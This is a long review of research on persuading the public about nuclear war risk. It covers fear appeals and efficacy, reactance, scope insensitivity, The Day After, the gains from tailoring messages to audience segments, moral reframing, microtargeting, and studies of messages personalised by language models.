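The case for being concrete about the action is stronger than the case for being concrete about the catastrophe. In the experiments O'Keefe and Hoeken collected, specific recommendations had a small but not dependable average advantage over general ones. "Ask your representative to vote for the treaty on Tuesday" costs no more to print than "support arms control", and it tells readers how to act. Long exercises seem to have used up people's patience in the tree-planting task, so the request should come before the reader tires. A campaign that wants people to write to legislators should measure its success by the number of letters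 they send.

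## Fear, the number of victims and the belief that action will help

A leaflet that describes the closed ports and failed harvests of a nuclear war will frighten some readers. Researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message that stresses a danger to persuade people to take a recommended action. Campaigners disagree about whether frightening people helps. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* contrasts the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which favours frightening messages, with the Drug Free Action Alliance, which thinks they don't work.

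The most widely used theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. Witte wanted one theory that could explain why scarier messages had persuaded more people in some earlier experiments and backfired in others.

### Acting on the danger or on the fear

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that a reader makes in sequence. The reader first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). Someone who finds the threat trivial or irrelevant stops there, and the message has no effect. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger of the gas and assumed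 their own homes had less of it than average.

A reader who feels threatened then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Worthington's *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a poster that warns students about icy pavements and recommends ice cleats. A student may be sure that cleats prevent falls but unable to afford them. If the message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on their past experience and existing beliefs.

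Readers then weigh efficacy against threat. As long as efficacy seems greater, they think about the danger and how to reduce it, which Witte calls danger control. When the threat seems greater, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. Witte calls this fear control. In both cases, the perceived threat determines how strongly they respond.

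The critical point is where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. Suppose a reader has moderate faith in a proposed arms treaty. A leaflet that makes nuclear war seem somewhat more threatening will increase the reader's support for the treaty. If the leaflet makes the war seem overwhelming without giving more reason to trust the treaty, the reader will give up and stop reading. A reader with complete faith in the treaty would never reach the critical point, and one with no faith in it would reach it almost at once.

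Witte placed nuclear fallout among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to prevent. Answers about extinction show a similar pattern. The Americans who gave typical citizens such a low score in Coleman and colleagues' survey rated the badness of extinction at 5.6 out of 7. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, so the two scores can be compared only roughly. The same people scored social movements a point higher than typical citizens, so they may find a request to join others in pressing a government more worthwhile than a request to act alone.

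People's questions after a disaster also suggest they want to know about efficacy. After the Chernobyl accident, European officials tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

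The model fits political campaigns less well than health campaigns. Witte's examples of fear control include angry protests by people who live beside a reactor. Protesting does not protect anyone from skin cancer, but it may be the action that the organisers of a campaign against nuclear weapons want. When only a government can remove a danger, it is hard to say whether angry citizens are dealing with the danger or with their fear.

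### Two reviews of the evidence

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

| Comparison | d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
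| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

An effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Fear appeals worked better with a statement about efficacy, but they also worked without one, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. High fear worked no better than moderate fear.

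Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were more cautious. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour, which left six studies. Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

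The reviews differ partly because they measured different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. For behaviour alone, the interval for the effect of messages that stressed only the severity of a danger ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so these messages may not have changed behaviour at all. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study in it that measured behaviour found that a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

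The two meta-analyses also differ in what they mean by low efficacy. A message that doesn't mention efficacy doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless, because someone who reads about tetanus may already know that there is a vaccine. Tannenbaum and colleagues' 154 samples without an efficacy statement therefore probably include many people who felt capable of acting. Peters and colleagues chose experiments that deliberately made efficacy high for some participants and low for others. This is a better test of Witte's model, but it rests on only six studies.

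Efficacy made a large difference in some of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment, threatening anti-smoking messages had an effect of −0.01 on smokers' intentions to quit when efficacy was low and 0.81 when it was high. But an experiment on exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux found the largest effect, 1.42, for a message with no efficacy statement. Each of its groups was small, so chance may explain that result.

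For nuclear war, the cautious view is the safer guide. Few readers already know of an action that would protect them, so a message that doesn't say what would help is more likely to leave them feeling helpless than a tetanus leaflet with the same omission. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, so the evidence is mostly about health. The gap between one-time and repeated actions comes from comparing different studies, but it suggests asking people for one vote or one letter instead of a lifetime of activism.

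There is less reason to worry that a message will be too frightening. Li and Dillard compared the fear people reported after reading experimental messages with the fear others reported after wars and natural disasters, and found similar levels. They argue that if too much fear made people resist, the experiments should already have shown it. But people who choose "very afraid" on a questionnaire in a laboratory may not mean the same thing by it as earthquake survivors do.

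### Being told what to do

People can also resist a message because it sounds like an order. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. "You must write to your representative today" is more likely to cause it than "you could write to your representative", although the request is the same.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies. Forceful wording made people angrier (r = .21) and gave them more negative thoughts about the message (r = .17). Whether a message described gains or losses made no difference. Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23). Multiplying the two anger correlations (.21 × −.23) gives an r of about −.05, or a d of −0.1, as a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. This may overstate the effect, because people who already disagree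 with a message are probably more likely to get angry at it.

Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes a separate analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard of 35 studies with 10,658 participants. They found the same sequence, in which forceful wording makes people feel their freedom is threatened, which leads to anger and counterarguments. These reactions reduced persuasion only weakly. Adding more forceful features, such as exclamation marks, did not predict a stronger reaction.

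Ma and colleagues studied only advice about personal health. Forceful demands on governments may cause less reactance, because a person who hears "governments must sign this treaty" doesn't personally have to give anything up, whereas a person told "you must stop drinking" would have to give up a pleasure. A campaigner can describe a nuclear war as severely as the facts allow and still leave the reader free to choose what to do.

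### Reminders of death

A warning about nuclear war also reminds people that they will die. According to terror management theory, people control their fear of death by protecting their self-esteem and defending the beliefs of their culture. If so, a reminder of death could make patriotic people more patriotic, and a leaflet that warns of nuclear war to argue against nuclear weapons might increase support for them.

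Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of terror management theory on the 89 samples whose messages contained the word "death". The theory predicts that these messages work better when the recommended behaviour raises people's self-esteem, worse when it threatens their self-esteem, and better after a delay. The data did not support any of the three predictions. When the behaviour threatened self-esteem, messages that mentioned death did have a lower average effect, as predicted (−0.11, compared with 0.48 for messages that didn't mention it), but the confidence intervals overlapped and the 0.48 came from only six samples.

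The evidence for the theory's more famous claim, that thinking about death makes people defend their culture, is also disputed. A 2010 review of 277 experiments put the average effect at r = .35, which is large for this field. Many Labs 4 then repeated a 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants. In the original, Americans who wrote about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4 found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect appeared in laboratories that had recruited as many people as planned. Campaigners have little reason to leave the word "death" out of a leaflet for fear of this reaction.

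### Why concern does not grow with the number of victims

A warning about a catastrophe usually includes a very large number, but people's concern hardly grows with that number, an effect called scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, researchers asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Prospect theory's value curve bends far too gently to explain this, because on that curve the deaths of 100 times as many birds would still feel about 58 times as bad. More likely, people picture one bird covered in oil and answer according to how that picture makes them feel.

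The psychologist Paul Slovic calls a similar loss of feeling about human deaths "psychic numbing", a term he took from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. Slovic and others also reported an identifiable victim effect, in which people help one named person more than victims described by statistics. In an experiment published in 2007, people who read about a hungry girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.38 to charity, while people who read figures about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14.

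These findings have not held up equally well. Later surveys have often found that people offer more to solve a larger problem, though much less than in proportion to its size. The identifiable victim effect looks weaker. A 2016 analysis of earlier experiments put it at r = .05, and Maier, Wong and Feldman found no effect when they repeated the Rokia experiment in 2023 with 1,004 people. These results give no strong reason to expect a leaflet about one named family in a nuclear war to persuade more people than a page of figures, though it might be easier to read.

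### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert and colleagues asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier posed a version of this question in which a nuclear war kills 99%. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst. The researchers then asked them whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

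Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should choose the gap between no catastrophe and 80%, since it contains four times as many deaths as the gap between 80% and 100%. Someone who cares about all future generations should choose the second gap, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. People who choose the second gap are treating extinction as uniquely bad. The researchers changed the question in several ways to find out what led people to this answer.

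| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future. Their sterility scenario supports this. More participants thought extinction uniquely bad when it came about through sterility instead of death, which removes most of the immediate suffering, although the American increase was small enough to be due to chance. The reminder about long-term consequences was only a few sentences long, and in Britain it doubled the share who thought extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people care about the future but don't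 think of it unprompted. Participants may also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted.

The last version promised a happy future but also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the promise of happiness. Of the 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk who answered the plain version, 86% thought extinction uniquely bad without such prompting.

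When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Campaigners can appeal to the first two, which a warning about the death toll leaves out. But people can judge extinction uniquely bad without wanting to spend money on preventing it, and making the scale of extinction clearer in Coleman and colleagues' experiment did not change participants' priorities.

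A nuclear campaign has less need to make this argument. Most people already think that killing 80% of humanity would be nearly as bad as killing everyone, and it is easier to imagine a nuclear war killing billions than leaving no survivors. Warning of extinction would invite a dispute about climate models and would probably add little to most readers' concern.

### The Day After and the nuclear freeze

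On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack that devastates a Kansas town. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, and *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (Physicians for Social Responsibility, 2018) puts it at more than 100 million. Few fear appeals have reached so many people at once. The closing text expressed the hope that the film's images would inspire nations and their leaders to avert such a war, but the film gave viewers no particular action to take.

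The nuclear freeze campaign had asked for something more specific. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, launched it in 1980 with a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters asked their neighbours to sign petitions, attend rallies and vote for the freeze in local and state ballots. In November 1982, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze ballot approved it. Signing or voting is a one-time action that almost anyone can manage, so self-efficacy was high. Response efficacy was more doubtful because the votes could not bind either government.

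The film therefore came out after the campaign had already had much of its success. Overpeck (2012) describes how the film became a major television event with weeks of news coverage and drew more of the public into the debate over nuclear weapons. But a master's thesis by Powell reports that Americans' belief that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared. The publicity does not seem to have reversed that decline.

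Two studies surveyed people before and after the broadcast. Crossen and colleagues conducted random national telephone surveys that evening to look for changes in attitudes. Many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race, and Crossen and colleagues call their results "unexpected" in the article's subtitle. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Their measures included the salience of nuclear war and whether people believed that their own political actions could help to prevent one. They argue that reports of opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact.

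Schofield and Pavelchak's measures suit Witte's model better than a question about arms policy. A film could make people think about nuclear war more often while convincing them that nothing they did would matter, and a poll only about the freeze would miss both changes.

Neither survey can isolate the effect of the film. People chose whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers. An interview on the same evening records a reaction that may fade within days. A two-week gap allows more time for other influences, including the publicity, the televised discussion that followed the film and news such as the Soviet walkout from talks in Geneva on nuclear missiles in Europe, three days after the broadcast. Support for a freeze was also high before the film, so it had less room to rise. Physicians for Social Responsibility credits the film with a major role in shaping American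 opinion, but the surveys cannot establish that.

Researchers also never randomly assigned one group to see only the film and another to see the film followed by a request to do something specific. That experiment would have tested whether an efficacy message turns fear of nuclear war into political action, and researchers could still run it with a new film.

Critics at the time worried more about the politics of fear than about whether fear worked. A columnist for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) recalled having called the film "nuclear pornography" and having argued that a politics of fear leads to a politics of hate. Ronald Reagan, who saw the film before the public did, wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent (Mental Floss). A freeze supporter could be just as frightened by the film and conclude that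 the country needed fewer weapons. Viewers who got no recommendation from the film had to rely on their existing beliefs about what would prevent a war.

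## What is gained by matching a message to its audience

Tailoring a message helps only if different messages work best on different segments. Two segments can disagree about nearly everything and still respond best to the same message. Ronald Reagan and a supporter of a nuclear freeze could watch *The Day After* and draw opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons, but that would not show that they need different messages.

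Suppose a leaflet about accidental launches raises support for an arms treaty by 5 points among people who already worry about nuclear war and by 1 point among people who don't. A leaflet about cost raises support by 3 points in the first group and half a point in the second. Although the two groups hold different opinions and respond very differently, the campaign should send everybody the leaflet about accidents, because it raises support more in both groups.

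### Working out the gain

The advantage of perfect tailoring over the best single message is

gain = Σ p_s max_m E(m,s) − max_m Σ p_s E(m,s)

Here p_s is the share of the public in segment s, and E(m,s) is the effect of message m on that segment. The left-hand term is the average effect across the public when each segment gets the message that works best for it. The right-hand term is the average effect when everyone gets the one message that works best overall. People's prior opinions do not enter the formula. If one message works best in every segment, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

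As an example, the table gives invented figures for how many points the campaign's leaflets on hunger, false alarms and cost each add to support for a treaty.

| Segment | Share | Hunger (A) | False alarms (B) | Cost (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 21% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Voters who value a strong country | 44% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| People who watch public spending | 35% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.42** | **2.67** | **2.05** |

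The best single leaflet is the one about false alarms, which raises support by 0.21 × 1 + 0.44 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.67 points. Giving each segment its own best leaflet raises support by 4 points in every segment, so tailoring adds 1.33 points, about half of what the single leaflet achieves. These figures favour tailoring, because each segment strongly prefers a different leaflet.

Campaigners also misclassify people. Suppose they send the right leaflet to 60% of each segment and split the rest evenly between the two wrong ones. A wrong leaflet adds 1 point on average among the parents, 1.5 among the voters who value a strong country and 2 among the people who watch spending, or 1.57 points overall. Tailoring then adds 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.57 = 3.03 points, and its advantage over the leaflet about false alarms falls from 1.33 points to 0.36. The advantage disappears if campaigners classify only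 about 45% of people correctly. If they guess at random, tailoring does worse than sending everyone the leaflet about false alarms.

A short questionnaire that puts people in the right segment 72% of the time, like the one Poortinga and Darnton wrote for Wales, would keep about half of the gain. But it works only on people who have filled it in. A campaign that posts leaflets to strangers has to guess their segment from an address or an age, and would probably be right less often.

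The campaign also has to estimate the effects of its messages, and chance makes tailoring look better than it is. Suppose three leaflets are equally good for everyone, so the true gain from tailoring is zero. The campaign tests them on 1,800 people in three equal segments, with 200 people per leaflet in each segment, and records answers on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Some leaflet will come out on top in each segment by luck. Luck has a larger effect there than in the overall result because each segment has only a third of the sample, so the formula will show, on average, a gain of about 0.6 points that does not exist. The campaign can avoid this error by choosing the messages with one group of people and measuring the gain on another.

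### Matching messages to motives

Most experiments on matching compare people given a message that suits them with people given one that doesn't, so they do not estimate this gain. In the example, the difference between those groups would be 4 − 1.57 = 2.43 points, nearly twice the true advantage of matching over the best single leaflet.

The largest collection of such experiments concerns motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values, as the Values Modes scheme is meant to do. For example, a volunteering charity might stress useful contacts to people who want to build relationships and the good of society to people with altruistic goals. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with a total of 206,482 participants. Matched messages were more persuasive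 than the comparison messages by r = .20 (confidence interval .18 to .22). That is a d of about 0.4, twice the typical gain that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for choices of wording.

The gain appears to depend on what a message is matched to. Earlier reviews of health messages tailored to people's beliefs, past behaviour or demographic background put the average effect between .06 and .10. A campaign that uses the Six Americas matches its messages to beliefs, so these lower figures may be the better guide for it, though they come from different subjects and researchers.

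The size of the advantage also depended on the comparison:

| What the matched message competed with | r | d |
|---|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the person's motives | .30 | 0.63 |
| A mismatched message of some other or unclear type | .28 | 0.58 |
| A message that has nothing to do with the person's motives | .19 | 0.39 |
| The same generic message for everybody | .17 | 0.35 |
| A message that mixes several appeals | .17 | 0.35 |
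| A message that matches the person's motives weakly | .16 | 0.32 |

The figure of .17 against a generic message is the best evidence for tailoring in this literature, because a generic message is the realistic alternative to a tailored one. It is still not the gain in the formula, because the generic message in an experiment is whatever the researchers wrote, whereas a campaign that tested several would send the strongest.

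Some of the 702 experiments have little to do with audience segmentation. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues explain that in many, researchers matched the message to the situation instead of the person, for example by advertising air conditioners as useful and greeting cards as sociable. These experiments had an average effect of .22, compared with .17 for those that matched messages to people. The average was also .22 when researchers created a motive in the laboratory just before showing the message. It was .17 when they measured people's existing motives, and .14 when they inferred motives from something like nationality, as a campaigner with a mailing list would.

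In their supplementary tables, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues divide the results in other ways that matter to a campaign:

| Studies | r |
|---|---|
| Consumer products | .24 |
| Political messages | .17 |
| Environmental messages | .16 |
| Health messages | .13 |
| Students | .22 |
| Adults recruited online | .15 |
| Outcome measured on the day | .21 |
| Outcome measured at least a day later | .08 |

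Nearly two-thirds of the studies used students, and about half concerned consumer products. Only 70 measured outcomes a day or more after the message. The drop in r from .21 to .08 may not be due only to the effect fading, because many of the longer studies tried to get people to stop smoking, which is hard to do with any message. Matching still had some effect months later (r of about .05).

The variation between studies is as important as the average. The prediction interval ran from −.38 to .66. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about half of future effects to be .20 or more and about one in ten to be −.20 or worse. With an effect of −.20 or worse, a campaign would have spent extra money on matching and persuaded fewer people than it would have without it.

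They also checked whether the literature exaggerates by running 152 tests on 11 possible sources of bias, such as poor randomisation and incomplete reporting. Of these tests, 32 were statistically significant, with 18 pointing to inflated effects and 14 to understated ones. Small studies tended to report slightly larger effects. Results from experiments that crossed two kinds of message with two kinds of person clustered just inside the conventional threshold for significance, which suggests that researchers had been selective about what they published or how they analysed their data. Peer-reviewed articles and unpublished theses gave similar averages.

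These checks are only partly reassuring, because they can miss a bias that most studies share, and the search ended in December 2018, when few psychologists registered their analyses in advance. The average may well be too high, but it would have to be far too high for matching to have no effect at all.

### The cost of the wrong message

When a matched message is more persuasive than a mismatched one, either the match has helped or the mismatch has done harm. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated these effects by adding a neutral message for comparison.

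In their first experiment, from 2015, a sample of 689 Americans imagined touring a recycling centre that was looking for volunteers. Some heard general drawbacks, such as that most days were less pleasant than the tour. Others heard drawbacks that threatened a particular reason for volunteering. People who volunteer to learn, for instance, might hear that the supervisor could give them inaccurate information. On a scale from 1 to 7, attitudes to volunteering there averaged 5.52 after the general drawbacks, 4.67 after a threat to one of the person's lesser motives, and 4.23 after a threat to one of the main ones.

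The second experiment, in 2020, more closely resembled a campaign. The researchers showed 1,101 Americans one of three adverts for an invented charity that aimed to cut crime and improve relations between the police and the public. In the liberal version, the charity offered education to people with criminal records. In the conservative version it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral version it promised to work with community leaders. The table shows how much each political advert changed attitudes to the charity compared with the neutral one, in standard deviations. The top row contains the researchers' own estimates, and the other rows are derived from their regression results.

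| Reader's politics, from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative) | Liberal advert | Conservative advert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.07 | −1.05 |
| 4 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.60 | +0.07 |

Moderate liberals liked the charity 1.12 standard deviations more after the liberal advert than after the conservative one. Nearly all of that difference arose because the conservative advert made them like the charity less than the neutral advert did, which an experiment without a neutral advert could not have shown. If the public consisted of these three groups in equal numbers, the best single message would be the neutral advert, and showing each group its best advert instead would raise average liking by about 0.05 standard deviations.

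Mistakes would quickly cancel such a small gain. A moderate liberal gains 0.07 from the right advert and loses 1.05 from the wrong one, so tailoring does more harm than good in that group if more than about 6% of its members get the conservative version. Mistakes can come from a mailing list, but people also show leaflets to their families and post them online, where other segments read them too.

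Only people near the ends of the scale responded clearly better to an advert aimed at their own side. A mismatched advert also made people more willing to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

These losses are probably larger than most campaigns would cause. The researchers wrote the adverts to provoke a clash, describing the charity's goals in openly political terms to Americans in an election year. A leaflet about the cost of nuclear weapons might bore a parent without offending anyone, but one that borrows one side's political language needs to reach the right people.

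### Arguments from the other side's morals

Moral reframing tries to use political differences without causing such a clash, by arguing for a policy from values that its opponents hold. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did much of the early work, reported in 2013 that conservative Americans became much more favourable to environmental protection after reading about purity and contamination than after reading about harm and care. In 2015 they reported similar results on other subjects, such as health care among conservatives and military spending among liberals.

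In a leaflet about nuclear weapons, a campaigner might argue to conservatives that patriots should not leave the country's survival to a faulty radar, while keeping the facts and the request the same as in a leaflet for liberals.

Later tests of moral reframing have given weaker and more mixed results. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest this is because the two sides' values overlap. The theory behind moral reframing is that liberals care most about "individualizing" values such as fairness, while conservatives also care about "binding" values such as loyalty and purity. But both sides hold both sets to some degree, and conservatives may hold them about equally. An argument from fairness therefore does not conflict with a conservative's morals, and replacing it with an argument from loyalty may gain little. They cite experiments by Blair Kidwell and others in which messages written for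 the other side did about as well as neutral messages, and sometimes better. In a 2024 study, Andrew Luttrell and a colleague found tentative signs that mismatched moral arguments put off liberals but not conservatives.

Language models can now write such arguments. In one of the experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the moral appeal fitted their ideology. A person one standard deviation more liberal also said they would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages. The experiment compared matched messages with mismatched ones, so part of the $2 may come from the mismatched messages putting people off. The ratings also measure how persuasive people thought the messages were, not whether the messages persuaded them.

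Moral reframing is most useful to a campaigner who can afford only one leaflet and usually argues from the values of one political side. If their warnings about nuclear war have always appealed to compassion, they can also appeal to loyalty in the same leaflet. This probably won't drive anybody away, since people on both sides value compassion and loyalty.

### One climate message or three

In *Preaching to different choirs*, Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2015) asked which climate messages motivate which segments. They surveyed 1,031 Australians and sorted them by values, beliefs and emotions into alarmed (34%), uncommitted (45%) and dismissive (20%) groups. They collected 60 real messages about preparing for bushfires, floods and other effects of climate change. Each participant saw six and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each one made them want to learn more and take action.

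The researchers coded every message for six features. Specific advice on what to do and strong negative emotion were associated with higher motivation in all three segments. Appeals to collective responsibility and mentions of financial losses made no difference in any segment. Dismissive people responded differently from the others to the remaining two features. Compared with the effects on alarmed people, mentioning climate change lowered dismissive people's motivation by 0.37 points, and stressing local impacts raised it by 0.20 points. The alarmed and uncommitted groups responded alike to all six features.

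The results of Hine and colleagues support sending one message to all three segments, although they conclude that communicators may need special messages for dismissive people and can send everybody else the same one. Leaving out the words "climate change" and adding local impacts helped with the dismissive and did no harm with the others. A message with local impacts, practical advice, strong emotion and no mention of climate change would therefore have been the best, or equal best, for every segment. By the formula, the gain from tailoring is zero, although the segments differed in their beliefs and even in their responses.

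In an earlier experiment that Hine and colleagues describe, Paul Bain and others found that Australians who denied climate change were more willing to act when they read that action would bring economic and technological progress, or a more caring society, than when they read that it would avoid the risks of warming. Believers responded equally to all these frames. A campaign could therefore send both groups a frame that works on deniers without being less effective among believers.

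Other experiments give a stronger reason to send different audiences different messages. Teresa Myers and others gave members of the Six Americas news articles that presented climate change as a threat to health, the environment or national security. The security article seemed to anger the Doubtful and the Dismissive. But the health article raised hope across the segments, so here too one frame could be used for everyone. In a small study of 99 Americans, reading about local effects made people who value wealth and power less inclined to protect the environment. Prospectors hold roughly those values, and Hine and colleagues could not explain why the result differed from theirs.

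The Australian study was correlational and did not use pairs of messages that differed in only one feature, so a message with strong emotion may also have had better pictures. The study's subject also made the simple plan possible. A householder can clear dry leaves from the gutters without believing in climate change, but asking voters for a carbon tax or a nuclear treaty requires naming the problem.

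### Microtargeting against the best single advert

Microtargeting is tailoring based on detailed data about individuals. It became notorious after 2016, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica said it had swayed elections by exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a British parliamentary committee later concluded that such targeting was contributing to a "democratic crisis". Neither statement shows how well the targeting worked.

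Some political scientists doubt that microtargeting gains much. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of the message or who saw it. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) treats this as the usual finding of research on political advertising. If an advert moves every group by about the same amount, E(m,s) hardly varies with s, and the formula gives a gain near zero.

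Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues came closest to directly measuring the gain from matching a message to its audience. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, describes their 2022 experiment. More than 23,000 people first either watched video adverts for a policy or saw only basic information about it. The policy was either a bill on immigration and citizenship or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to find the advert that worked best overall and to train a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people the best overall advert, a random advert, an advert the model had chosen for them, or only the basic information.

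The fresh sample keeps lucky results in the first stage from being mistaken for a gain. Adverts chosen by one characteristic, such as party, shifted support for the policy 70% more than the best single advert. The model could use up to four characteristics, including age, ideology and moral values, but using more than one did not increase the effect.

The strongest evidence for tailoring is the 70% advantage of tailored adverts over the best single advert, which is the right comparison. Tailoring by party membership was enough, which suggests that campaigners may not need elaborate psychology to benefit. But the advantage would matter little if the best single advert had moved people by only a point. The benefit also varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Few organisations could run a first stage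 with 23,000 people, and a campaign that guesses who will like which advert has no reason to expect the same result.

For some decisions, detailed data may help more. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* tested messages meant to get people to choose efficient light bulbs. It estimated how people would have chosen under the best single message, which was about energy independence, and under messages picked for each person. On its index of energy use, where lower is better, targeting on the 20 most useful facts about a person scored 1.84, against 1.88 for the single message. With ten facts, the advantage was only 0.01. The paper estimates that a 0.01 improvement can go with a fall of more than 0.5% in energy use, so even the small gain might be worthwhile if the data were free.

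Campaigners' judgement is a poor substitute for testing. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff, who tend to be young, urban and very political, mistake what works on them for what works on voters who are none of those things. In a tailored campaign, the same staff have to make that guess once for each segment.

### Messages that a language model writes for one reader

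A language model can remove the work of writing a separate message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether these separate messages work better. They asked 8,587 people for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, used the facts to write a message on one of four political issues while the person waited. Other participants got the model's best untargeted message, a message based on false facts about themselves, or no message.

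The untargeted message moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points and the accurately targeted ones by 4.8. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that targeting helped. In 2025 Lisa Argyle and colleagues found a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their AI messages moved people 2.5 to 4 points away from their original positions on a policy, and neither customising the message nor letting people converse with the AI was demonstrably better than a generic message.

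Other researchers have found that personalised adverts do work better. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call the benefits of microtargeting "well-established". They compared political adverts that matched a person's personality with adverts that did not, and found that the matched adverts were still more persuasive when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

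Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Adverts that fit a person's personality do better than adverts that don't, while a message personalised by GPT-4 does no better than a good message for everyone. Both can be true, as in the three-leaflet example when classification is poor. Age, religion and party may also be weak clues to which argument will convince a person. A newer model, or one that knows much more about the reader, might choose arguments better, but it would probably write better general messages too.

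The same technology makes it easier to write and test a larger number of general messages. Suppose the true effects of possible leaflets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a campaign can measure them accurately. On average, the best of three leaflets will be 0.85 points better than a typical one, and the best of ten will be 1.54 points better. Choosing the best of ten instead of the best of three would therefore add about 0.7 points. In the example with the parents and the patriots, tailoring with a questionnaire that is right 72% of the time adds 0.65 points.

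## How the public divides over AI

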